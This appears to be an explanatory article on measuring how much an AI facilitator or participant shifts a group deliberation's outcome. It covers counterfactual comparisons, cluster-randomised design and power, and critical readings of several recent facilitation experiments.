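# Auditing how much an AI participant or facilitator shifted the outcome of a deliberation

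## What it means for an AI to shift a deliberation

Deliberation is structured discussion in which a group exchanges reasons before its members give their opinions, make a decision or agree on a joint statement. Juries, hiring committees and citizens' assemblies all deliberate. In recent years, researchers and organisers have begun to use AI in these discussions, mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can read a transcript and write a reply within seconds. A model can argue a case alongside the human members, chair the meeting, or write up what the group thinks. In any of these roles, it may lead the group to a different outcome than it would otherwise have reached. Auditing the AI's influence means measuring that difference, which requires defining exactly what "otherwise" means.

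Much of the method comes from the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. As the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes it in *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers first poll a random, representative sample of the public on an issue. They then send the sample balanced briefing materials and invite them to a weekend meeting, where participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts and political leaders. Afterwards, participants answer the original poll again. The Lab counts more than 150 of these events in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and some of the changes in opinion are large. At a 2011 poll in South Korea, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

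Those 35 points reflect the whole event. Fishkin and Luskin (2007) use the term "deliberative treatment" in *Deliberative polling*, and that treatment combines briefing papers, experts, moderators, the other participants, and time to think. A before-and-after table can't separate the moderator's effect from the rest, whether the moderator is a person or software.

### Three roles and three outcomes

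An AI participant contributes arguments. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild et al., 2025) mentions language models that researchers have set up as "devil's advocates" to put contrary opinions to the group. An AI facilitator guides the discussion but does not vote. It may have a very small role. The automated moderator in *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff et al., 2026) keeps a visible queue of speakers, gives each of them up to 45 seconds, and lets the group vote to move on. Other AI facilitators summarise, ask questions and call on quiet members by name. An AI drafter turns the members' views into the group's statement. One example is the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that writes consensus statements on social and political issues.

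People who study facilitation distinguish process interventions, such as keeping time, managing turns and helping the group pull its points together, from content interventions, such as recommending an option or bringing in new information. An AI that keeps to process may still shift the outcome. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide a budget between three charities, with real donations at stake. A language model facilitated some of the rounds. The researchers read the transcripts afterwards and noticed that the facilitators often repeated and formalised outlying proposals when they summed up, so that a split one member had floated was presented to the group as a starting point. This qualitative evidence does not prove that the summaries changed how groups divided the money, but it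 is enough to show that an auditor cannot assume an AI had little influence because its role was limited.

The outcome of a deliberation can be a decision, a distribution of opinions, or a written text, and each can change without the others. Opinions may shift by ten points without changing the decision. A drafter may drop a reservation from the final statement even though no member's opinion has changed. Auditors therefore have to specify which outcome they are measuring, and a finding about one does not apply to the others.

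An AI can change a discussion without measurably changing its outcome. In an experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, 281 groups of five people had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. The researchers distributed ten facts about each city so that every member's own briefing favoured Myloria, while all the facts together favoured Eldoron. This is a hidden profile task, in which a group can find the best option only if members share what they alone know. In some groups, OpenAI's model GPT-4o acted as facilitator. It had no information about the cities, and it posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. These groups brought up 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no facilitator. Yet 23% of them chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups without a facilitator, and the researchers could not distinguish the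 differences among their four conditions from chance variation.

### Steering and convergence

Many evaluations of AI facilitators measure whether the group came to agree more, which is separate from whether its views moved in a particular direction. Suppose three people rate a proposal at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100. If they finish at 40, 50 and 60, their average is still 50 but they have converged, which means their disagreement has fallen, regardless of which way they moved. If they instead finish at 30, 60 and 90, they disagree as much as before, but each has moved up by 10. An AI that produces such shifts in a consistent direction is steering the outcomes, whether or not anyone intended it to.

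Parisi and colleagues observed steering without a significant gain in convergence, so an evaluation that measured only consensus would have missed the effect. In the larger of their two studies, 225 groups each went through three rounds in random order: one with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator instructed to watch for specific failures such as premature agreement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played both facilitators. The researchers measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. Neither facilitator raised it significantly, perhaps because groups already agreed so much that there was little room for improvement. But one charity, the Global Fund for Women, received on average 5.5 percentage points less under the failure-watching facilitator than in the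 rounds without one, and 3.8 points less under the summarising facilitator.

### The AI's effect as a contrast

The philosopher David Lewis thought of a cause as something that makes a difference, and specifically "a difference from what would have happened without it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea back to a remark of Hume's and forward to present-day epidemiology and econometrics. Applied to a deliberation, it gives a simple formula. Write Y for the outcome on some numerical scale, for instance the percentage of members in favour. Then

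AI's effect = Y(with AI) − Y(alternative).

Both terms refer to the same group, on the same question, at the same time. They are potential outcomes, meaning the results the group would produce under each arrangement. Only one can be observed. If the group met with the AI, an auditor has to estimate Y(alternative) from other groups or in some other way.

The formula is also incomplete until someone specifies the alternative. Several philosophers have argued that all causal claims have this gap. Jonathan Schaffer holds that the full form of such a claim is that one thing *rather than another* caused one result *rather than another*. The Encyclopedia's example is a woman, Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the same cake. Both claims are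 correct, and neither depends on anyone's point of view once the comparison is explicit.

For an AI facilitator the most obvious alternative is no facilitator at all. Another is a human being in the same role, and a third is the same AI sending different messages. The choice changes the number. Alsobay and colleagues ran several alternatives side by side, so the same AI facilitator has several effects on the number of facts a group shared:

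| Alternative to the AI facilitator | AI's effect on facts shared |
|---|---|
| No facilitator | +2.9 |
| A one-time message asking members to share what they know | +1.58 |
| A human facilitator | +2.47 |

The AI's advantage over having no facilitator shrinks by almost half when the AI is compared with a single written reminder instead. The reminder's effect, 1.32 facts, was too small for the experiment to establish firmly. The human facilitators were ordinary recruits with brief instructions, so the 2.47 figure doesn't show how the AI would compare with a professional.

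An alternative can also keep an activity and remove only the AI. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants prepare for a group discussion in a dialogue with an AI that prompts them to reflect. The experiment has two comparison conditions, one with no structured reflection and one in which people reflect unassisted. Comparing the AI condition with no structured reflection measures the combined effect of reflecting and using the AI, so only the comparison with unassisted reflection isolates what the AI adds.

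A comparison can fail to isolate the AI's effect even when the AI is present in every discussion. In two of the deliberative polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed, the researchers compared people who took part with people who only answered both surveys and received no briefing. An automated moderator ran every discussion room. The comparison therefore shows how deliberating differed from not deliberating, but the moderator's effect remains unknown because no room went without it.

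The third kind of alternative, the same AI with different messages, suits questions about the AI's conduct. A resident who complains that an AI chair summarised her side unfairly wants to know what would have happened with a fair summary, not what would have happened without a chair. Parisi and colleagues used this alternative in their larger study, which gave one model two sets of instructions. Their smaller study gave three models the same instructions, so it compared one AI with another. A city deciding whether to pay for human moderators needs to compare the AI with a human. The right alternative depends on the purpose, and a figure for "the AI's influence" has no definite meaning without a stated alternative.

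### A running example

Suppose a city asks a large panel of residents whether to close a shopping street to cars. The proposal goes ahead only if at least 60% support it. The panel meets in small groups, which are randomly assigned to have either an AI facilitator or no facilitator. Each row of the table shows what the whole panel's result would have been if every group had met under that row's condition.

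| | Support before | Support after | Change | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the AI | 50% | 62% | +12 | passes |
| AI-free groups | 50% | 57% | +7 | fails |

Support rose by 12 points in the groups with an AI (first row), but it also rose by 7 points in the groups without one, because of the residents' own arguments and whatever else happened in the meantime. The AI's effect is therefore the difference between the final levels, 62 − 57 = 5 points, rather than the full 12. Subtracting the two changes also gives 12 − 7 = 5, because both sets of groups started at the same level.

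The AI's five-point effect is less than half of the movement in opinion, but without it the street would have stayed open to traffic. The effect on opinions is separate from the effect on the decision. If the groups without the AI had ended at 62% and the groups with it at 67%, the AI would have moved opinions by the same five points, but the proposal would have passed either way. The subtraction also does not show how large a shift would amount to capture, where the decision no longer counts as the residents' own.

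Suppose a third arrangement, with a human facilitator, would have produced 61% support. The AI's effect compared with that arrangement is one point, and the street closes either way. An opponent of the closure can still truthfully say that the AI changed the decision, and the city can truthfully reply that any competent chair would have brought about the same result. They disagree about which alternative to compare the AI with, and more data won't resolve that.

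### From single groups to an estimate

The example treats its percentages as exact. Real estimates always have some uncertainty, because they come from a limited number of groups and groups differ a great deal.

Random assignment lets chance decide which groups get the AI, so the two sets of groups differ at the outset only by luck. The control group goes without whatever is being tested, so in a test of the AI it consists of groups without the AI. A standard deviation measures spread and is roughly the typical distance between individual results and their average. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI had no effect.

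In the hidden profile experiment, Alsobay and colleagues give the AI's average effect of 2.9 extra facts as 0.61 standard deviations, which puts the standard deviation at just under five facts. The effect was therefore considerably smaller than the ordinary differences between groups. The p-value was below 0.001, which makes luck an implausible explanation. The size of the effect is less certain, because the published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 4.5 facts, a range that spans a factor of three or so.

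A result that is not statistically significant needs the same care. Groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city 8 percentage points less often than groups without a facilitator. With 70 groups in each condition, a rough calculation from the percentages puts the 95% interval for the difference between a fall of about 23 points and a rise of 6 or 7. In the running example, five points were enough to reverse a decision. An experiment of this size could have missed an effect several times larger, so its finding of "no significant effect" on decisions should not be treated as evidence that the effect is close to zero.

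Someone who makes enough comparisons will find a few small p-values by luck. Parisi and colleagues chose their sample size to test consensus, and they describe the shifts in donations as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators make eighteen comparisons. The usual strict correction multiplies each p-value by eighteen. The reported p-value for the Global Fund for Women is below 0.001, so it would stay below the 0.05 threshold even after this correction. That makes the shift credible, though the evidence would be stronger if the shift had been predicted in advance and then found in a second experiment.

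### Hard cases

An AI can visibly persuade people without changing the outcome if a human would have made the same argument anyway. For example, in a discussion about closing a street, the AI points out that delivery vans could still use it before ten in the morning, and several residents decide to support the closure. Another member had the same point in her notes but kept quiet because the AI had already made it. Without the AI, she would have spoken and support would have ended at the same level, so the AI's effect on the outcome is zero.

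Philosophers call this preemption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard version, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire after seeing the first pull the trigger. The first assassin clearly caused the death, even though it would have happened without her. In a related case, symmetric overdetermination, two causes both run their course and either would have been enough, as when the AI and a resident make the same point at the same moment. Lewis regarded such cases as poor tests for a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Subtracting one contributor at a time gives each an effect of zero, which sounds absurd if it means that nobody persuaded anybody.

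In *Responsibility and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a way to measure responsibility for an outcome, even when no single contribution decided it. Their example is an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but if five voters had switched, the count would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. They define a contribution's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that contribution. In the 11–0 election, N is 5, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, N is 0 for each of the winner's voters, so their responsibility is 1. A contribution that is not a cause gets 0. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) claims that this measure matches, at least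 qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

In the street closure example, suppose that 100 residents vote, 62 of them in favour, and that the AI won over five of those 62 and turned no one against the proposal. Without the AI, support would have been 57, below the 60 needed to pass. The outcome depends on the AI without any other vote having to change, so N is 0 and the AI's responsibility is 1. If the AI had won over only two people, support without it would have been 60 and the proposal would still have passed. One other supporter would have to switch before the AI's two votes became decisive, so N is 1 and the AI's responsibility is 1/2. In both versions, an individual supporter has a responsibility of 1/3, because two others would have to switch before her vote became decisive.

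Degree of responsibility measures how close a contribution came to being decisive, whereas the AI's effect is the distance between the outcomes with and without it. In the case of the delivery vans, the AI's effect is zero, however active it was, because the city would have the same street without it. Auditors who want to know who supplied the winning argument have to examine the discussion itself and report their findings as a separate result.

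Whether an AI changed the outcome depends on how finely the outcome is described. Without the AI, the resident with the notes would have made her point a little later and in other words, and the final statement would be unlikely to match the actual one word for word. In enough detail, the outcome would always have been different. Lewis met the same difficulty when he considered treating events as "fragile", so that any change in when or how an event happens makes it a different event. On that view, a dinner that slows the action of a poison is a cause of the death. An audit should therefore fix in advance how coarsely to describe the outcome. "Passes or fails" and "percentage in favour" are usable descriptions, but "the exact text" makes nearly every AI influential by definition.

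*Opposite shifts cancel out in an average.* If the AI raises support by 10 points in half of the groups and lowers it by 10 points in the other half, the average effect is zero even though the AI shifted every group. In the charity experiment, each group divided a fixed budget, so any money one charity lost went to the others, and the average shift across all charities had to be zero. Parisi and colleagues found the effect because they examined each charity separately.

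Shifts can also cancel out among individuals. Suppose four residents rate the closure at 2, 4, 6 and 8 before the discussion and at 8, 6, 4 and 2 after it. The average and spread are unchanged, but two enthusiasts have changed places with two sceptics. Goyal and colleagues measure this reshuffling with Kendall's rank correlation, which equals 1 when everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else and falls as people swap places. In two international deliberative polls, the order of opinions changed more among participants than among people who only answered the surveys, on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Disagreement among participants rose on some questions and fell on others, while among people who only answered the surveys it generally fell. An average effect of zero is thus compatible with a great deal of influence. It does rule out steering on average,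 which is often what an auditor most wants to know about, but only for the question and the set of people included in the average.

*The AI prevents a shift.* In a variant of the running example, support rises from 50% to 62% in AI-free groups but stays at 50% in groups with the AI. The AI's effect is −12 points, and it has blocked a proposal that would have passed. Anyone who looks for influence only where opinions moved will miss this, because a before-and-after poll of the groups with the AI shows no change. The AI chair may have kept returning to objections that the residents would otherwise have dealt with and put aside.

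Prevention also shows why the choice of alternative matters within a single meeting. In a much-discussed example by Ned Hall, reported in the Encyclopedia, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on unharmed. The boulder made him duck, and ducking let him walk on, yet it seems wrong to credit the boulder with his walking on. Similarly, suppose an AI facilitator misstates the cost of the closure and corrects itself five minutes later, with no lasting harm. The AI had no effect compared with having no facilitator, but its correction had a considerable effect compared with the same AI leaving the error uncorrected. An auditor who made only the second comparison could present the AI as having rescued the discussion from an error the AI itself had made.

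What an AI leaves out raises a similar problem. A facilitator that never mentions the bus routes has an effect relative to one that does, and the same is true of every other fact it might have mentioned. If a gardener fails to water somebody's flowers and they die, most people blame the gardener and nobody blames the Queen, though the flowers would also have lived if she had watered them. The usual explanation is that watering was the gardener's job. Similarly, comparing an AI that omitted a fact with one that mentioned it is worthwhile when there was some reason to expect the AI to mention it, such as an instruction to present the main arguments on both sides.

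### Size and merit

This arithmetic doesn't measure how well the AI behaved. A five-point shift in favour of the street closure may have come from an AI that corrected a false rumour about the cost or from one that invented a traffic study. Chockler and Halpern also separate causing an outcome from being to blame for it. Their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and they treat blame as a further step that depends on what an agent knew or should have known. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets is fully responsible for the prisoner's death and the other nine are not responsible at all, but each of the ten bears a tenth of the blame. By that reasoning, a city that used an AI facilitator after seeing it shift support by five points in trials would bear a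 different degree of blame from a city that had no reason to suspect a shift, even if the two panels ended with the same vote.

In a hidden profile task, researchers can call a shift towards Eldoron an improvement because they built the problem and know the best answer. A question such as whether to close a street has no known best answer, and participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute for one. In the charity experiment, people preferred the rounds with an AI facilitator, and many praised it for including everyone, but Parisi and colleagues found that speaking turns were no more evenly spread than before and that money had moved away from one of the charities. To judge whether a shift was good, somebody has to examine whether the AI's claims were true, whether its summaries were fair to the people it summarised, and whether members knew enough about its role to discount it if they wished.

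## Comparing with groups that deliberate without the AI

Researchers can estimate what a panel would have decided without the AI by asking similar groups to deliberate without it. In a randomised experiment, the organisers recruit people, poll them on the question, sort them into discussion groups and randomly choose which groups get the AI. Every group has the same briefing, question and amount of time. Afterwards the organisers poll everyone again and record what each group decided or wrote. The estimate of the AI's effect is the average outcome of the groups with the AI minus the average outcome of the groups without it.

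Experimenters have to randomly assign whole groups, because an AI can influence people who never use it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) ran online discussions among 680 Americans in groups of five and gave some of the groups AI writing tools. Their findings suggest that once AI-assisted comments appeared in a thread, the rest of the conversation got worse, even among people who weren't using the tools. If an experimenter gave the AI to two members of a group and compared them with the other three, those three would already show part of the AI's effect.

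Random assignment makes the two sets of groups comparable at the start. They stay comparable only if the AI doesn't affect who leaves or which groups organisers discard. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* recruited 1,465 people, of whom 1,173 finished in complete groups of three. Dropout rates did not differ detectably between conditions, although different kinds of people may have left each one. In the hidden profile experiment, Alsobay and colleagues excluded any group with a member who sent no messages. An AI facilitator that calls on quiet members could prompt them to send a message, keeping their group in the data while a similar group without the AI would be excluded. Seven groups failed the inclusion rules with the AI facilitator and seven failed with no facilitator, so there is no sign that this happened. Organisers can avoid the problem by excluding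 groups only on information from before random assignment.

### Why the group is the unit

People who deliberate together influence one another, so their opinions are not independent. If one member of a five-person group makes a memorable speech, all five answers may move together, and an analyst who counts them as five separate pieces of evidence will be too confident. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike members of the same group are. It is the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 when members of the same group are no more alike than strangers and 1 when every group is unanimous.

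Suppose individual answers have variance σ², the square of their standard deviation. Members of a group share a part ρσ², and the remaining (1 − ρ)σ² varies from person to person. Averaging over the m members of a group shrinks the individual part but leaves the shared part as it was:

variance of a group's average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The average across m independent people would have variance σ²/m. The factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide an equally precise estimate.

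Take an experiment with 40 groups of five in each arm, where an arm is the set of groups in one condition, and let ρ be 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 200 people in each arm are worth 200/1.8, or about 111. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 0.05 threshold. The smallest effect that meets this standard is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, where n is the effective number of people per arm and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the threshold, and 0.84, for the 80%. With n at 111, the result is 0.38 standard deviations. Other values of ρ give very different answers for the same 200 people:

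| ρ | Design effect | Effective people per arm | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 167 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 111 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 67 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 40 | 0.63 |

On a yes-or-no question with support near 60%, one standard deviation is about 49 percentage points, so 0.38 standard deviations is roughly 18 points. An experiment of this size would usually miss the five-point effect that led to the shopping street's closure in the running example. To detect five points with the same reliability, the city would need about 540 groups of five in each arm. Making the groups bigger would help much less than adding groups. At a ρ of 0.2, a group of any size provides no more information than 1/ρ = 5 independent people.

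Ignoring the grouping also produces false positives. In the 40-group example, an analyst who treats the 200 people in each arm as independent will report a significant effect about 14% of the time when the AI has no effect, instead of the intended 5%. The simplest safeguard is to reduce each group to one number, such as its average opinion, and compare those numbers. A multilevel model also accounts for the grouping, by estimating the variation between and within groups together, and it can take account of differences between individuals.

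Planning is difficult because much of the similarity within groups develops during the deliberation. When a computer assigns strangers to groups at random, ρ starts near 0 and rises as discussion makes each group's answers more alike, so an estimate from the opening poll will be too low. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, the median consensus score after the rounds without a facilitator was 100 out of 100, or complete agreement, so three people's final answers often gave little more information than one person's.

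### The charity experiment

That experiment is the clearest evidence so far that an AI facilitator can push a group's decision in a particular direction, though its weaknesses show how hard this is to establish. In the larger study, 675 people in 225 groups completed the task, and in the smaller one, 204 people in 68 groups did. Each group considered all nine charities once over three rounds, and members privately divided the budget before and after each discussion. Participants knew that groups with more agreement would have more influence over how $7,200 in real donations was divided.

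The main outcome was the gain in consensus over the discussion, measured on a 100-point scale. In the larger study, groups gained an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the failure-watching one. Each figure has a standard error of about 2, so none of the differences can be distinguished from chance. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, which fits some of their alternative measures but not this one, where groups with the failure-watching facilitator gained less than groups without a facilitator.

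Because every group went through every condition, the researchers could compare each group with itself. Some groups are simply more agreeable than others, and a paired comparison removes that difference. For this design, the number of groups required is

G = (z₁ + z₂)²/d²,

where z₁ reflects the significance threshold, z₂ reflects the desired chance of detection, and d is the effect in standard deviations of the within-group difference. The researchers tightened the threshold to allow for two comparisons with the rounds without a facilitator and aimed to detect a d of 0.19. That takes 264 groups, and 225 finished, enough for a d of about 0.21. The smaller study needed 86 groups for a d of 0.35 and finished with 68, enough for about 0.39. Both were therefore somewhat less sensitive than planned, but a large effect on consensus in the larger study is unlikely.

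The Global Fund for Women's share of the money nevertheless fell by 5.5 percentage points under one facilitator and 3.8 under the other. The drop was not visible in the final payout, in which the charity received $712 of the $6,281 that the larger study distributed. That is 11.3%, slightly more than an equal ninth. Only the rounds without an AI showed that it would probably have received more.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators changed how groups divided the money by repeating proposals. The summarising facilitator had instructions not to suggest any allocations of its own, but restating a member's unusual split can make it the starting point for everyone else. The shifts tended to be larger for charities whose allocations varied more among the groups without a facilitator, as expected under this explanation.

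In one transcript from the smaller study, three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. One proposed 40/40/20. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but offered to change. The facilitator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, pointed out that the orphans' charity might get nothing and asked whether anyone wanted to make a case for it. It then proposed 50/50/0 and asked the members to confirm it, which they all did. Since all three had said they preferred the animal charities, they might have agreed on the same split without help. In another round, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini opened with three splits of its own, and one member's entire first proposal was "option b". Supplying content in this way is a more direct way to influence a group than repeating what its members say.

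Repetition alone doesn't explain why the Global Fund for Women lost money on average. Repeating outlying proposals could raise a charity's share as easily as lower it, so either the facilitators mostly repeated proposals that gave this charity a low share, or those proposals must have had more influence. The researchers offer keyword lists and transcripts as evidence, but no count of which proposals the facilitators repeated. The shift and its explanation therefore need to be judged separately, because the explanation has weaker support.

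The analysis behind the shift was exploratory, and the researchers did not calculate how many groups it would need. Each group considered the Global Fund for Women only once, so the researchers could not compare a group with itself. They had to compare groups that discussed it with an AI with different groups that discussed it without one, about 75 in each condition. When researchers examine many outcomes with limited data and report the largest shift, they are also likely to overestimate its size, because luck helped make it the largest. A repetition of the experiment would probably find a shift of less than 5.5 points.

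The result remains significant after correcting for the eighteen comparisons between charities and facilitators, but only if the original p-value is sound. The researchers used Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, and do not state whether each data point was a person or a group. If it was a person, the test treated three people who had just agreed with one another as three independent observations. If every group had agreed completely, a p-value of 0.001 would become about 0.06. The finding may well remain significant, because the published p-value is below 0.001, perhaps far below, and agreement was not always complete. A reanalysis with one number per group would show whether it does.

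Three features of the design add to the uncertainty:

- *Earlier rounds may have carried over.* With the conditions in random order, about two thirds of the rounds without a facilitator came after the group had already met at least one AI. Habits picked up from it, such as going round the table for proposals, could have made those rounds less AI-free than they look. The first round is free of this problem, but only about 25 groups per condition discussed the Global Fund for Women in their first round.
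- *Both shifts rely on the same comparison.* If the groups without a facilitator happened to be unusually fond of the charity, both facilitators would appear to have steered money away from it. The two figures are not independent confirmations of each other. The published comparison uses only the final allocations, although the researchers also had each person's allocation from before the discussion and could have used it to adjust for such luck.
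- *The smaller study had no AI-free arm.* Its Gemini facilitator appeared to raise the share of the International Fund for Animal Welfare, but the comparison was with the groups without a facilitator in the larger study. No random draw separated those two sets of people. Before any discussion, groups in the smaller study already agreed less, with an average consensus score of about 46 against 51.

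The facilitators more likely than not moved some money, but the evidence does not show how much. The evidence also comes from small, fast models released in 2025, and a different model might favour a different charity.

### Process and direction

Most other experiments with AI-free groups measured how people discussed, and few tracked how their opinions changed. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested ArgumentBot in two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in Britain. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had surveyed 66 experts and compiled a list of arguments for and against. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list and randomly picked an argument that nobody had made, which the bot posted, beginning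 with "Have you considered". The control groups had the same discussion without the bot.

Groups with the bot used more arguments, not counting the bot's own messages. In the first experiment they averaged 16.2 distinct arguments, against 14.7 in the control groups. In the second, they averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers had labelled the bot, against 15.4 in the control groups. The first experiment had about 120 groups per condition. When each group counts as one observation, the difference of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.5, so the result doesn't depend on treating individuals as independent. Vuk and colleagues also report that it holds in multilevel models. The bot did not make participation more even, and in the second experiment people in most of the bot conditions rated the discussion as less representative.

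None of this shows whether the bot made people more or less favourable to AI in healthcare. The researchers asked for each person's stance before the discussion, but the outcomes they report are arguments, participation and perceptions. The design could easily have pushed opinion in one direction. In a group of enthusiasts, the arguments that nobody has made will mostly be objections, so even picking at random from the unused arguments on a balanced list would push against the majority. The researchers could have tested this by asking for each person's stance again at the end.

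In their hidden profile experiment, Alsobay and colleagues used the number of facts shared as their main outcome and also recorded which city each group picked. They describe no poll before the discussion. The briefing papers are a rough substitute because the facts given to each member favoured Myloria, but members may not have preferred Myloria after reading them. The results therefore allow a comparison of final choices between conditions but don't show whether any member changed their mind.

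Comparing with groups that had no AI can show where the AI's help was lost. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. The researchers then worked out what each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad points its members had mentioned. Eldoron, the best city, would have won in 63% of the groups with the AI and 60% of those without a facilitator, so the extra facts hardly changed which city the shared evidence supported. In both conditions, far fewer groups actually chose Eldoron. Information about Myloria influenced their choices more than information about the other cities, probably because members had started out preferring Myloria.

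*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap between sharing information and using it. Groups had to identify the best of several candidates, with 46 discussions in each of three conditions: no facilitation, group-level facilitation and individual-level facilitation. Group-level facilitation was best at bringing out information about the right candidate. Individual-level facilitation was better at turning limited knowledge into the right decision, and succeeded in nearly all the groups where at least one member had enough information to prefer that candidate. An auditor who counted only the facts shared would have ranked group-level facilitation above individual-level facilitation, which would be wrong for some purposes.

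The experiment on AI-guided reflection did measure direction. Its 1,173 participants formed 391 groups, each of which discussed one of three American policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by the police. Before the group discussion, some participants prepared by spending seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask about their reasoning. Everyone gave an opinion at the start, after the preparation and after the discussion.

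Participants in all three conditions moved, on average, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale against facial recognition and against the Medicaid requirements. The researchers found no difference in direction between the conditions. The total amount of movement was also similar, at 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with unassisted reflection and 0.79 without reflection. Someone who had polled only the chatbot group might have attributed the shift to the chatbot.

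The conditions differed in when people changed their answers. During the preparation, 30.1% of people with the chatbot changed their answer, compared with 23.0% of those who reflected unassisted and 17.4% of those who did neither. People who had not reflected then shifted more during the group discussion. If the researchers had stopped after the preparation, they would have overestimated how many minds the AI eventually changed.

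*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* concludes that the chatbot does not systematically steer people. That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but the equal amounts of movement alone don't support it, because two groups can move equally far in opposite directions. The experiment was also less sensitive to steering on a single policy than its size suggests. If the groups were spread evenly, there were about 43 per condition on each policy. If ρ was 0.2, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Pooling the policies would give more precision, but a push towards one policy could cancel a push against another.

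Discussion quality, the study's main outcome, was 0.31 standard deviations higher with the chatbot than with no reflection, and 0.27 higher than with unassisted reflection. The same model, Google's gemma-4-31b-it, powered the chatbot and graded the discussions. The researchers checked its grades against those of another Google model and against human judgements of 108 messages. These checks lower the risk that the model gave higher grades to a style it had encouraged, but a grader from another developer would have been a stronger test.

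A Finnish experiment should add direct evidence on attitudes. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a study from spring 2026 in which about 400 university students deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. Its 2×2 factorial design independently varies whether students learn about the topic with AI and whether their viewpoints are combined with AI. Every student counts in both comparisons, so each one compares about 200 people with the AI to about 200 without it. With groups of five, that is the same size as the worked example above, and the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.38 standard deviations. With groups of ten, it would be 0.47.

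The University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students participated in the Student Compass* reports that 680 students volunteered and the organisers selected 591. The university's call for participants, *Student Compass*, promised a trained moderator, so the AI seems to have been used in addition to a human moderator. The researchers surveyed attitudes before and after, but their abstract gives no results. The summary of the event's final report, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*, describes recommendations for the university's AI guidelines. Recommendations alone can't show the AI's effect, which requires comparing the students who had the AI with those who did not.

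### What the AI-free groups should contain

Comparing groups that have an AI facilitator with groups that have none measures the combined effect of what the AI wrote, the time it took up and the members' knowledge that an AI was present. In the charity experiment, the summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per round, while the three human members together wrote 128. People in those rounds had to read more in the same five minutes, and they took 14 turns between them instead of 15. A city deciding whether to switch the AI on needs to know the combined effect. To find out whether the wording of the summaries steers the discussion, a developer would need control groups that receive neutral messages of the same length at the same moments.

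The reflection experiment shows how controls can match time and activity. People in the condition without reflection watched an unrelated seven-minute video, so they reached the group discussion after the same delay as everyone else. Those who reflected unassisted answered written questions about their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. These questions closely followed the chatbot's instructions.

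The same approach would clarify ArgumentBot's results. Two of the researchers wrote the explanations of the arguments in advance, and the language model was used mainly to identify which arguments were missing. A control group given a printed list of all the arguments, or randomly chosen ones at the same intervals, would show how much the model added. Without such a group, the experiments show that introducing arguments through this bot made the discussion more varied, but much simpler software might have done as well.

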